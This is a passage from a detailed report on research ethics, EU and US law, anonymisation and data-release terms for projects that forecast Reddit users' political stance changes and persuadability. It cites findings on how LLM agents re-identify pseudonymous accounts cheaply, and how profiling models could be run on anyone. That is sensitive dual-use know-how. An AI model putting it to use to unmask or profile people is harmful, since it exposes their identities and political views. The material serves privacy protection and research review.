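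*Crossing Margins* concludes that moderators cannot consent on users' behalf, because nobody elects them and they govern informally. That seems right. A moderator can refuse a project for the forum, but cannot agree to the profiling of a particular member. Forums whose moderators refuse will also be missing from the data, so if forums on one side of a debate refuse more often, the model will learn mainly from the other side.

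*Notice with an opt-out* means announcing the project on the forum and removing anyone who objects. It takes a few weeks and some staff time, and it distorts the data least because most people do nothing. But people who do nothing may not have agreed, since anyone who had already left the forum will never see the notice. In the 2018 survey, 29% of respondents said they would opt out of all academic research on their tweets if they could, so if only 1% of a forum's users opt out, the most likely explanation is that few read the notice. A notice may also change what people write, so the team should collect only posts written before it appeared.

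In *data donation*, participants download a copy of their own account data and choose what to give the researchers. The team has to recruit participants and usually pay them, and those who take part will be more patient and more trusting of research than most people. They may also leave out the posts that best show a change of mind. But the team can survey them and learn what they think even if they have stopped posting.

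Whether to require consent should depend on what the project produces. For a study that reports only patterns across a forum, notice with an opt-out is usually enough if the moderators don't object. A project that gives anyone outside the team a forecast about a named account, or that estimates individuals' persuadability, should use posts only from people who have agreed to take part. Measuring persuadability requires an experiment, so the researchers will have to approach participants anyway.

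### Reddit's terms and the old archives

Reddit lets academics use its data under conditions quoted in *PETLP* (2025), a guide to handling social media data in AI research. The use must be non-commercial. Researchers may publish their results if they notify Reddit beforehand, credit it and anonymise what they report. They may not pass on the data or anything derived from them, and Reddit gives "models trained using Reddit data" as an example of a derived product.

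It is less clear whether researchers may train a model at all. Reddit's terms for its data interface (API) give no right to train machine learning models on users' content without the express permission of the rights holder, who under the user agreement is normally the person who wrote the post. But the ban on redistributing trained models suggests that academics may train them, since it would otherwise have little purpose. A team should describe its model to Reddit and get a written answer.

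Until 2023, most researchers avoided these questions by using the Pushshift archive, which anyone could search or download. Reddit withdrew Pushshift's access that year and later restored it only for moderators' use. The old data still circulate, and *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts about managing time, used a Pushshift-derived archive distributed through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service. *What Parents Can See* used a different archive, Arctic Shift, and acknowledges that the archive redistributes Reddit content without a licence and that Reddit's terms still apply to the posts.

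The archives remain popular partly because the official API is so limited. *Crossing Margins* reports that the API returned only the latest 1,000 posts from each forum, far too few for a long posting history. But downloading an archive does not give a team any permission that the archive's creators lacked.

Some researchers argue that breaking a platform's terms is justified when the platform could otherwise block scrutiny of its own conduct. This argument is reasonable for an audit of Reddit's recommendations, but it hardly applies to a project that studies Reddit's users, because Reddit's restrictions often serve those users' interests.

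### Posts that users have deleted

Deletion is the only clear signal most users can give about their old posts, and they use it often. Joseph Reagle's *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* analysed three popular forums where people ask for advice on sensitive matters. Users had deleted roughly half of the submissions, most within a day, according to the summary on his page *Reddit Research Ethics*. Pseudonymous users clearly still care about what stays online, though people may delete less on political forums.

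An archive that copied a post before its author deleted it still contains the text. Reddit's guidance for developers requires anyone who stores its content to remove posts and comments that users have deleted, even if the stored copies no longer carry usernames. Researchers are often less strict. The *r/ADHD* team excluded posts that users had deleted before the archive copied them, but not those deleted afterwards. The team also checked that the originals of the excerpts it paraphrased were still visible.

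Removing deleted posts makes a forecast less accurate and sometimes removes the evidence of the opinion shifts that researchers want to study. If a user writes pro-Brexit comments for two years, then changes their mind and deletes them, the remaining history makes it look as if they always opposed Brexit. In a sample of 5,000 users, of whom 500 changed their stance, the measured rate of change would fall from 10% to 5% if half of those 500 had done this.

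That is a reason to report how many posts the team removed, but not to keep them. In the 2018 survey, 64% of respondents were uncomfortable with researchers using a public tweet that the respondent had since deleted. A team should check which posts are still online just before training the model and again before publication.

### European law on inferred opinions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any team based in the EU, and to teams elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. It covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A username is an online identifier, so replacing it with a code produces pseudonymous data, which the GDPR still protects. Rizoiu and colleagues state that they kept no personally identifiable information beyond posted usernames, but those usernames are enough to bring the whole dataset under the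 regulation.

Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including data that reveal political opinions or concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-184/20 that this prohibition also covers data from which such traits can be inferred. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These included the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could infer a person's sexual orientation, so the Court held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data.

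Xia, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated or Segregated?*, provide an example of such an inference about politics. They gave each political forum on Reddit a score *l*, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), based on who posts there. A user's leaning was the average over those forums, weighted by the share *p* of the user's political comments in each:

leaning = p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + …

Xia and colleagues labelled users with scores below zero as Democratic and those with scores above zero as Republican. For example, a user who wrote four of ten comments in a forum with a score of −2 and the other six in a forum with a score of 1 would get 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, and count as a Democrat. Yet that user wrote mostly in a right-leaning forum and may never have named a party. For 2018 alone, the researchers inferred leanings for over 81,000 users.

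The label falls under Article 9 even if it is wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A stance forecast that is right a quarter of the time therefore needs the same legal justification as a perfect one. An uplift score is less clearly a political opinion, since it describes how someone would respond to a message. But a team that calculates the score from a history of political comments is still processing political opinions.

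### The exceptions for public data and research

One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". A comment on a forum that anyone can read without an account usually qualifies if the user chose to make it public, but the exception does not necessarily cover inferences drawn from the comment. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024, the Court held that his statement did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation for personalised advertising (C-446/21).

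That case concerned advertising, and a court might be more lenient with researchers, but its reasoning fits stance forecasts well. A user who wrote "I voted Leave" has made that opinion public, but not their probable stance on Scottish independence or the chance that they will regret their vote by the autumn. A cautious team should assume that the exception covers only the posts and look for another for the predictions.

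The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR is the most likely to apply. It requires a basis in EU or national law, processing that is proportionate to its aim, and safeguards for the people concerned. The details differ by country. German law, for example, allows such research without consent if it is necessary and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people studied. Article 89 also requires researchers to collect no more data than they need, and to work without identifiable data if they can achieve their purpose that way. Researchers also need a legal basis under Article 6, which for a public university is often its public task.

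People keep several rights under the research provisions:

- *Information.* A team that gets data from somewhere other than the person must normally tell them. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it may publish the information instead. A public notice is therefore close to a legal minimum.
- *Objection.* A user can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The team can refuse if the research is necessary for a task carried out in the public interest.
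- *Erasure.* A user can ask the team to delete their data, unless this would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one user in 5,000 will rarely do that, so the team should expect to comply. It also has to decide in advance whether it will retrain the model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would define scientific research in the GDPR and make it easier to reuse data for that purpose. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying anyone from it.

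A leaked draft went further and would have limited special categories to data that directly reveal a trait, removing most stance forecasts from Article 9. The Commission left this out of the published proposal. The European Parliament and the Council can still amend the proposal and must adopt it before the law changes, so a team should check the text in force before it starts collecting data.

### Ethics review in the United States

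In the United States, federal rules require review for research on "human subjects", meaning living people a researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. Public posts usually fall outside this definition. For this reason, *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, sent its interviews through ethics review but not its Reddit data. The institutional review process for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reached the same conclusion about posts on teenagers' reliance on chatbots, some of which mentioned self-harm and suicide. However, a review board did examine and approve *What Parents Can See*, which used similar material.

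A project that forecasts opinion shifts has a weaker claim than the *r/ADHD* study to fall outside the federal definition of human subjects research. The *r/ADHD* team supported its claim by noting that it had collected no usernames, profile information or posting histories, but forecasting requires posting histories. The definition also covers researchers who *generate* identifiable private information, and a reviewer could argue that a score for someone's persuadability fits that description. A review board may still classify the project as exempt because the underlying posts are public.

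Even a full review would miss much of the risk, because under the federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among a study's risks. A board can consider whether the research will distress forum users, but misuse of the model by a campaign or a government is largely outside its remit. An American university that wants such misuse considered has to create a separate review.

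### A case: ten years of comments from 5,000 users

Suppose a team at a German university wants ten years of comments from 5,000 users of a political forum on Reddit. It plans to download the comments from an archive, add what the same people wrote elsewhere on Reddit, train a model to forecast their stances on immigration, and give each user a persuadability score. A software company has offered to pay for the computing in return for a copy of the model.

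Only 1,500 of the users still post. If a fifth of them consented, the team would have 300 people, which is too few, and they would be unusually active and trusting. The reviewer therefore lets the team make the forecasts without asking for consent, provided it notifies users, allows them to opt out and publishes only aggregate results. The moderators agree to the study but object to collecting comments from other forums, where members discuss their health and relationships, so the team drops that part. The reviewer rejects the persuadability scores because nobody consented to them. The team may recruit volunteers who donate their data for a separate experiment.

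The company has to withdraw because Reddit's terms don't allow commercial use or transfer of the model. The team asks Reddit for written permission to collect the comments and train on them. It then compares the archive with the live site and discards everything users have since deleted. If Reddit refuses permission, the reviewer should not approve using the archive instead.

Under data protection law, the team relies on the university's public task and the German research exception, and does not claim that the users made their future stances public. Because it will process political opinions on a large scale, it must first complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. It keeps the usernames, stored separately from the comments, so that it can find and delete the data of anyone who objects.

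The team also has to show why it needs ten years of comments. In the Hacker News tests by Zhao and colleagues, selecting a user's most recent comments worked about as well as searching for the most relevant ones. The reviewer asks for a pilot with 200 users that compares one, three and ten years of comments. If forecasts of stance changes are as accurate with three years of comments as with ten, the team is not allowed to collect the other seven.

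At an American university, the same team might have received an exemption within days. It would still need Reddit's permission, and the GDPR could apply if many of the forum's users live in the EU, because forecasting their stances is a way of monitoring their behaviour.

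## Anonymising posting histories and testing the result

Researchers cannot currently publish long posting histories and be confident that the writers will stay anonymous. Removing usernames and place names helps only a little, because AI systems can match an account to a person by what the person writes about. Stronger measures protect the writers better, but they remove wording, dates and opinions that a forecasting model needs. None of these measures protects people outside the dataset, because anyone who has the trained model can run it on those people's public posts.

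### What it takes to identify an account

Re-identification means finding out which person or account a pseudonymous record belongs to. It used to require a skilled investigator or structured data, such as a table of film ratings. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models could re-identify users from ordinary posts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

In one test, researchers collected the profiles of 338 Hacker News users who linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they could check the results against real names. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to process. On two smaller sets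 of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of people.

In a larger test, researchers tried to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 accounts. Language models summarised the accounts, compared the most similar ones with each LinkedIn profile and gave the best match a confidence score. When the researchers discarded low-confidence matches until 99% of the rest were correct, the method still correctly matched 45.1% of the users. An older method that compares lists of attributes, such as cities and employers, matched 0.1%.

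Reddit users were harder to match. In one test, the researchers tried to link people's activity in r/movies to their activity in five smaller film forums, using only their film reviews. At 99% precision, recall was 2.8%. About half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. This is a problem for forecasting projects because they need long histories, which tend to provide more material for matching.

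Leaving a gap in the dates offers limited protection. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two parts a year apart, their system matched the two parts for a third of the users at 99% precision.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's main and secret accounts would. The recall figures are therefore probably higher than they would be for people who guard their identity.

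### A worked example with 10,000 histories

If a team releases 10,000 pseudonymous histories, someone who tries to match them at 99% precision will make one wrong match for every 99 correct ones.

| | Easy case (Hacker News and LinkedIn) | Hard case (Reddit film forums) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.1% | 2.8% |
| Correct matches | up to 4,510 | 280 |
| Wrong matches | about 46 | about 3 |

The easy case assumes that all 10,000 people have a public profile to match. If only 1,000 do, the system will make 451 correct matches and about 5 wrong ones among them. If it also wrongly matches 0.5% of the other 9,000, that adds 45 wrong matches. Precision then falls to 90%, meaning about one match in ten identifies the wrong person.

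In the hard case, a match links a history to another pseudonymous account, which may not reveal a name. Even so, 280 people could have political comments and forecasts tied to their other writing under a different username. Running the web-searching agent on all 10,000 histories would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a campaign or security service could easily afford.

### Removing names and changing the wording

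The simplest measure is to replace usernames with codes. This stops readers from looking up an account directly and doesn't affect the forecasting model, since every comment keeps its text and date, and each writer's comments stay linked. But anyone can copy a distinctive sentence into a search engine or an archive of the forum and find the original post and its username. The codes also have to be random. If a team calculates them from the usernames with a standard formula, an outsider can apply the formula to a list of usernames and see which codes match.

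Further protection requires changing the text. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, compared several ways of doing this. They used a language model to write 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives. They then chose 143 interviews that at least one AI system had matched to the right person, changed the text and tested whether AI systems could still make the match.

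| Treatment of the text | Interviews identified, average of 12 AI set-ups |
|---|---|
| No further change | 75.1% |
| Names and places masked | 62.0% |
| Masked and paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Revealing passages removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Because of the selection, these figures are useful for comparing treatments but not for estimating the risk on an ordinary forum. Each text was also a single interview, much shorter than a typical posting history.

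Masking software recognises names of people, places and organisations, but it misses clues that depend on context. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked by to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The phrase refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, so a language model can infer that the writer lived in Glendale, Arizona, although the comment names no place. In Wen and Li's test, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews.

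Masking can remove words that political research needs. A model of opinions on Brexit relies on words such as "Brussels" and "Theresa May", so the team has to keep a list of public names that the software should not mask.

Deleting the messages in which people describe themselves is also not enough to hide their traits. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, deleted such messages from AI chat histories and had a language model guess the users' traits from the rest. Its F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, though it misclassified half of the women as men. Most of the information about country and gender was in the first 5% of a history, so releasing shorter histories would not hide those traits.

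Paraphrasing is most useful for the few comments that researchers quote in a publication. It defeats searches for the exact words and does not affect the model, which can still learn from the originals. Paraphrasing an entire dataset is less effective because the facts remain, and a user who mentions being a dentist, keeping bees and having triplets is easy to find however the comments are worded.

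Anonymisation can also hide a person's writing style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe a writer's habits from a few samples and then rewrite the text to remove those habits. On blogs and reviews, this reduced the F1 score of author-recognition software by 60% to 70%. The protection is partial, since Lermen and colleagues' system relied mainly on what people said, not how they said it.

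Paraphrasing can also corrupt the labels that a forecast depends on. If a paraphrase turns "I might even vote Leave now" into "I support Leave", the dataset will contain an opinion shift that never happened.

### Rewriting posts with a language model

A more thorough method is to rewrite each text until a language model can no longer infer private details from it. Staab and colleagues built a system in which one model guesses attributes such as the writer's age and location and explains its reasoning. A second model then changes the passages that revealed them, and the two repeat this for several rounds. After three rounds, the share of attributes guessed correctly fell from 66.3% to 45.3%.

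The best results required a large commercial model, so a team would have to send people's posts to another company. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, avoided this by training small models that can run on a team's own computers, using examples of text rewritten to hide personal details. These models protected privacy about as well as GPT-4, with a similar loss of meaning. *AgentStealth* (2025) describes another small model, trained both to infer personal details from text and to hide them.

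The most recent of these systems, *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026), rewarded a small model for rewrites that hid attributes while staying readable and close to the original. On synthetic comments, the share of attributes guessed correctly fell from 62.0% to 26.0%, and to 19.5% after further rounds. But increasing privacy also removed much of the content. On a scale where 1 means the meaning is unchanged, the rewrites scored 0.61 before the further rounds and 0.42 after them.

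Such a loss could easily turn a carefully qualified opinion into a vague one. The system also learned to hide only eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and its designers did not test it on political views. Hiding those views would defeat the purpose of a stance forecast, because the model has to learn them.

The method is also slow for long histories. A full round of rewriting and checking takes 13.8 seconds per text. One round for 5,000 Reddit users with 784 posts and comments each (the average in Park and colleagues' data) would take a single machine about 626 days if it processed one text at a time. Rewriting without the check would take about 29 days.

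A more basic problem is that these systems judge each comment separately, while clues from several comments can be combined. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes how a delivery screenshot, a favourite snack shop and a station on the way home can together reveal roughly where someone lives. Even if only 1% of rewritten comments still contained a useful clue, a history of 784 comments would contain about eight.

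The last two treatments in the table change less text. Removing the most revealing passages deleted only 2.6% of the characters, but these may include the job loss or move abroad that explains why someone changed their mind. Replacing true details with false ones hides people about as well, but the false details make the dataset unsuitable for studying why opinions change.

### Releasing features or group totals

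A team can also release only numbers calculated from the text, such as each user's polarity score and number of comments in each period. This stops people from searching for quotations and recognising writing styles. A simple forecasting model can still use the numbers, but a language model that reads comments cannot.

The numbers can still identify a user. The invented Brexit user wrote ten comments in one period and seven in the next. Someone with an archive of r/Brexit could count every user's comments in the same periods, and after five or six periods only one account might match. Rare combinations of tastes can also identify people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment on Netflix ratings. In the version with the least data, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

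Replacing exact numbers with ranges makes more people look alike. A table has k-anonymity if every record is identical to at least k − 1 others, so with k = 10 an outsider can narrow a user down to no fewer than ten records. If all ten people turned against Brexit, though, the outsider learns that the user did too, without knowing which record is theirs. Wide ranges also hide small shifts, and some models would lose most of their inputs. *EVOLVE-X* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to predict how social media users change. It combines age, gender, occupation, location, friends, past posts and reactions at every time step, and few people would match on all of these, even in ranges.

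Publishing only group totals protects people much better. Readers can learn almost nothing about any one user from a table showing that 300 of 2,000 users moved towards remaining in the EU. Small groups and repeated releases need care, however. If a team reports that 12 of 40 users shifted, and then 11 of 39 after one person opts out, anyone who knows who left can work out that this person had shifted. Totals cannot replace individual histories for training a model, but a study of how opinion on a forum changed may not need to release anything more.

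### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result, such as a trained model. It doesn't make the original posts safe to publish. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are the same except that one also contains a particular person's posts. A randomised training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

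P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how much the two probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring δ, including the person can make any result at most 11% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times. A small epsilon therefore gives a strong guarantee, while a large one promises little, although the actual risk may be much lower than the limit.

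Differentially private training limits how much each record can change the model and adds random noise. This makes it harder to find out whether someone's posts were in the training data, or to get the model to repeat them. But Lermen and colleagues point out that neither differential privacy nor k-anonymity was designed to counter attacks in which language models read people's posts.

Reviewers should ask whether epsilon applies to each post or to each person. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that protecting each record separately gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records. By the simplest calculation, an epsilon of 0.01 per comment becomes 7.84 for a person with 784 comments. More precise calculations can give a lower figure, but people who post more are still less protected.

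Chua and colleagues trained a small language model on about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron to measure how much protecting all of each person's data worsens the model's predictions. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 with ε = 8 and 35.2 with ε = 1. On book summaries, where they protected each book instead of each person, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 with ε = 1.

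These results are for models that generate text, so the effect on a stance forecast could be different. But the email experiment used at most ten messages per sender, and the same cap would discard almost 99% of the history of a Reddit user with 784 items. The noise would probably also hide patterns that only a few users share, and people who change their stance are often a minority.

### How published studies use the word "anonymised"

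Park and colleagues write that all their experiments used "publicly available and anonymized data" without personally identifiable information. But their system reads users' posts and comments, and they have made their data public. If the files contain the original wording, the data is pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because searching for a sentence from a post could lead to its author even if the team removed or replaced the usernames.

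Zhao and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they anonymised user identifiers, but elsewhere they more accurately say they pseudonymised them. Their prompts contain the titles of earlier discussions and the user's own comments, so someone with the prompts could find the original thread. The users come from Hacker News, where Lermen and colleagues ran their most successful tests. Each user's history covers 9 to 17 discussions and is shorter than those of Park and colleagues' users, but a single searchable comment is enough to find the thread it came from.

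In *Recon*, Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) modelled how eight people respond in conversation, including two Reddit users they call User A and User B. They describe the Reddit material as pseudonymous and acknowledge that some risk of re-identification remains. They do not plan to release their datasets or trained models. Withholding the data probably protects the two users far more than the pseudonyms do.

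If a team says its data is "anonymised", a reviewer should ask what the team removed, whether the posts keep their original wording and dates, and whether anyone has tried to identify the writers. Data is anonymous only if nobody can trace it to a person by means reasonably likely to be used. When trying to identify a writer costs a few dollars, a team needs strong evidence to call its data anonymous.

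### Testing a dataset before release

The researchers should test the dataset on people who have agreed to it. Trying to identify the people in the real dataset would cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. A test could have six steps:

1. *Start with synthetic accounts.* SynthPAI, the collection that Kim and colleagues used, contains comments based on 300 invented profiles. These can show whether a model infers a writer's age or location after anonymisation, without putting anyone at risk. But invented people have no lives elsewhere on the web, so they cannot show whether someone could find a real person.
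2. *Recruit volunteers from the same forum.* They should agree in writing to an attempt to identify them. The group should include heavy posters, people who guard their privacy, and some with no other public profile, who will show how often the test produces false matches.
3. *Anonymise their histories exactly as planned for the release.* Then search for sentences from the processed text. If the original posts come up, the measures have already failed.
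4. *Try to link accounts.* Split each volunteer's history into two parts at least a year apart, process one part, and hide the other among thousands of synthetic histories. Count how often a matching system pairs them correctly.
5. *Ask a separate team to identify the volunteers.* It should use several current AI systems and count a person as identified if any of them succeeds. If a system refuses to try, that is not evidence that the data is safe. The team should record wrong names as well as correct ones and delete all of them after the count.
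6. *Run the forecasts again on the processed data.* If the histories no longer improve the forecasts, there is little reason to release them.

The attacking systems used in the test should be stronger than the system that rewrote the text. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their model only for making an attacker guess wrong, it learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger attacker could recover the information.

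Before the test, the team should decide how many identifications would stop the release. A good result from a small test is weak evidence. If nobody identifies any of n volunteers, the highest true rate that fits this result at the 95% confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 100 volunteers is identified, the upper limit on the identification rate is about 3%, so a release of 10,000 people could still include up to 300 who are identifiable. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 volunteers with none identified. Even then, the result would apply only to people like the volunteers.

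The test result would also go out of date as models improve. On the unmasked interviews in Wen and Li's test, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. A team can repeat its test with better models, but it cannot recall copies of a dataset that others have already downloaded.

### People who were never in the dataset

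Anonymising the training data protects only the people in it. Once a model has learned how earlier comments relate to later opinions, someone can run it on the public posts of any other user. Even if the Brexit user opts out and the researchers delete all of that user's comments before training, anyone with the finished model can download the comments from Reddit and get a forecast.

Forecasting systems are built to work on new people. Park and colleagues note that theirs "applies to new users without additional training". Each prediction requires a language model to process only about 3,400 tokens (short pieces of text), so scoring thousands of people would take little computing power. The general-purpose models that Zhao and colleagues tested needed only a posting history, with no training on the task.

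Differential privacy does not protect people outside the training data either. It limits what a model can reveal about individuals in that data but still lets the model learn general patterns, which can be used to make forecasts about strangers. A private model that keeps its accuracy is therefore just as useful for targeting them. Protecting them depends on who can run the model, which gated access can restrict, and on how much of their posting history remains public.

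## Choosing what to release, to whom and on what terms

Researchers can usually publish their paper and group-level results, but should almost never publish forecasts about individual accounts. Code, labelled data and trained models need separate decisions, because each would save a misuser a different amount of work. A data use agreement can deter recipients who have a job or a reputation to lose, but it cannot recover data that someone has already copied. Facebook found this when a researcher's app supplied data on tens of millions of people to the campaign firm Cambridge Analytica.

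### What each part would give a misuser

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what researchers can share by how easily outsiders could use it, from a bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a finished product. The less researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs. General-purpose language models have since reduced the differences between the middle levels, because they can write much of the missing code from a detailed paper. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that they can also do some of the profiling without any release. A reviewer should therefore ask what a release would let someone do that they couldn't already do with such a model.

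A *paper* gives a misuser modest help, mostly by showing which methods work, but its text can expose people. Zhu and colleagues hide the usernames of their two Reddit users but name the forum and state that both are among its most active members, which narrows the search considerably.

Releasing *code* usually saves others some programming time, but it matters much more if the code takes a username and returns a prediction. Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee (2022), in *Fast Few shot Self-attentive Semi-supervised Political Inclination Prediction*, built a system that collects a Twitter account's data and predicts its owner's party in about a minute. Without any hand-labelled training examples, it was right for 93.7% of a set of American accounts that included politicians. They warn that exposing people's politics could harm them after a sudden change of regime, and they say any service should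 therefore report only aggregate statistics. But they also planned to publish the code for collecting data and making predictions, which anyone could then run on a single person.

*Labelled data* can supply a record of how particular people responded, which a general-purpose model lacks. Its value to a misuser varies a lot. Anyone can look up the deltas on r/ChangeMyView, and a language model can produce new stance labels. Responses to randomly assigned messages, which a persuader needs to estimate uplift, are much harder to replace.

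*Trained weights*, the numbers a model has learned, may add less than one would expect. In tests by Park and colleagues with Llama-3.3-70B, an untrained model that summarised the user's most recent posts achieved more than half of their trained system's improvement in F1. The weights also become less useful as newer models appear, since the trained system's profiles hardly helped GPT-5. Still, nobody can recall weights after release.

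*Individual scores* take no skill to use. A security service can sort accounts by forecast in a spreadsheet and start with the highest scores. Other researchers seldom need the scores, because they can recalculate them if they have access to the data and the model.

A reviewer should also consider the parts of a model's release together. Code released this year and weights released next year may each look harmless, but anyone with both could run the model on any public account.

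### What published projects chose

Park and colleagues released their code and data, and their ethics statement does not discuss how others might use them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) is even more open, with all data and code available and an online demonstration in which people can try to persuade a simulated person. Its participants at least gave informed consent to the study, unlike the Reddit users in Park and colleagues' data.

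Zhu and colleagues published their method and a link to code but withheld every dataset and trained model, which they acknowledge limits reproducibility. Their best result came from experiments on the public answers of two former British prime ministers in Parliament, which anyone may reuse under an open licence. Releasing only that dataset would have let others check the result without exposing the Reddit users.

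A promise of restricted access can fail if the rest of the release is open. In *Decoding Susceptibility*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a model to estimate how readily Twitter users believe false claims about Covid-19. The model scores each user from −100 (most resistant) to 100 (most susceptible) based on their recent posts. When human judges compared pairs of users, the model's scores matched their judgments 72.9% of the time. The judges saw only the users' tweets, so the test did not measure whether the scores matched what the users believed.

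One paper's ethics statement lists stigmatisation and targeted attacks as risks. It says a data use agreement will prohibit "any malicious or harmful use" and require recipients to acknowledge that the scores may be wrong. But a footnote says all the code, the trained model and all collected data will be released, and it lists no conditions. Anyone with the code and data could retrain the model without signing the agreement. The ban is also too vague, since few campaigns would call their own work harmful.

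In *TruthStance*, Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2025) published 523,360 comments from the social network Truth Social, along with information about the commenters, such as follower counts. They warn of political profiling and harassment, and encourage researchers to avoid interpreting individuals' data and to report results for groups, but nobody has to agree to this before downloading the files. The licence is unclear, because they describe it as non-commercial but abbreviate it as "CC BY 4.0", the name of a licence that allows commercial use. They released the dataset as a fixed snapshot, so comments that people delete later will remain in it.

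*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* states that nothing "optimized for persuasion" was released beyond its auditing pipeline. But the pipeline tests rewritten messages on simulated users, so someone could use it to search for persuasive wording, though such wording may not sway real people.

Two other projects chose more carefully what to make public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* released 24 example transcripts and the measures calculated from the rest. Others can reproduce every reported result without the full conversations, which a UK AI Security Institute policy bars the team from sharing. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) shares its labelled claims and its prompts for generating persuasive falsehoods only on request. The team plans to publish the 280 claims used in its experiment, the de-identified responses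 and the aggregated results.

### What a data use agreement needs

*OpenMHC* (2026), a project that shares health data from wearable devices, offers a useful example of release terms. Recipients must agree to use the data only for non-commercial research and not to try to re-identify anyone. They need written permission to pass on any of the data, and must report any re-identification to Stanford University's privacy office. They may train generative AI models on the data only if nobody could recover it from the models.

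An agreement for opinion forecasts also has to protect people outside the dataset, because a recipient could run the model on them. It needs at least six clauses:

| Clause | What the recipient agrees to | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use the material only for a stated research question, and never for campaigning, marketing or policing | Require a written plan and fresh approval for any change |
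| No re-identification | Make no attempt to find out who wrote a post, and report accidental discoveries | Keep the data on a server without internet access and record every query |
| No scoring of named people | Run the model only on the supplied data or on volunteers who have agreed | Host the model and accept only approved inputs |
| No onward transfer | Pass on no data, weights or anything made from them | Give each recipient a copy with its own hidden markers |
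| Deletion | Delete all copies and any models trained on them by a fixed date | Close access to the server, or inspect the recipient's storage and backups |
| Audit | Let the provider check records and storage at short notice | Schedule the first check in advance and suspend anyone who refuses |

The hidden markers can be invented accounts that appear in only one recipient's copy. If a copy contains 20 of them and someone leaks a random tenth of its records, the chance that at least one marker appears in the leak is

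1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

This identifies the source of a leak only if the team sees the leaked data. A campaign that uses a copy privately would probably go undetected. The ban on scoring named people is similarly hard to enforce once a recipient has downloaded the weights, which is a good reason to host the model instead of releasing them.

The researcher's university should also sign the agreement, because it can discipline staff and has more to lose from a lawsuit. The agreement should also cover any company the researcher owns. However, it binds only those who sign it, and would not bind a foreign intelligence service that steals the data. Legal limits on later users are therefore needed as well.

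### How the terms failed at Cambridge Analytica

*Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes how an academic tool became a source of campaign data. Cambridge Analytica did not contest the case, so the FTC accepted the facts in the complaint without testing them at a hearing.

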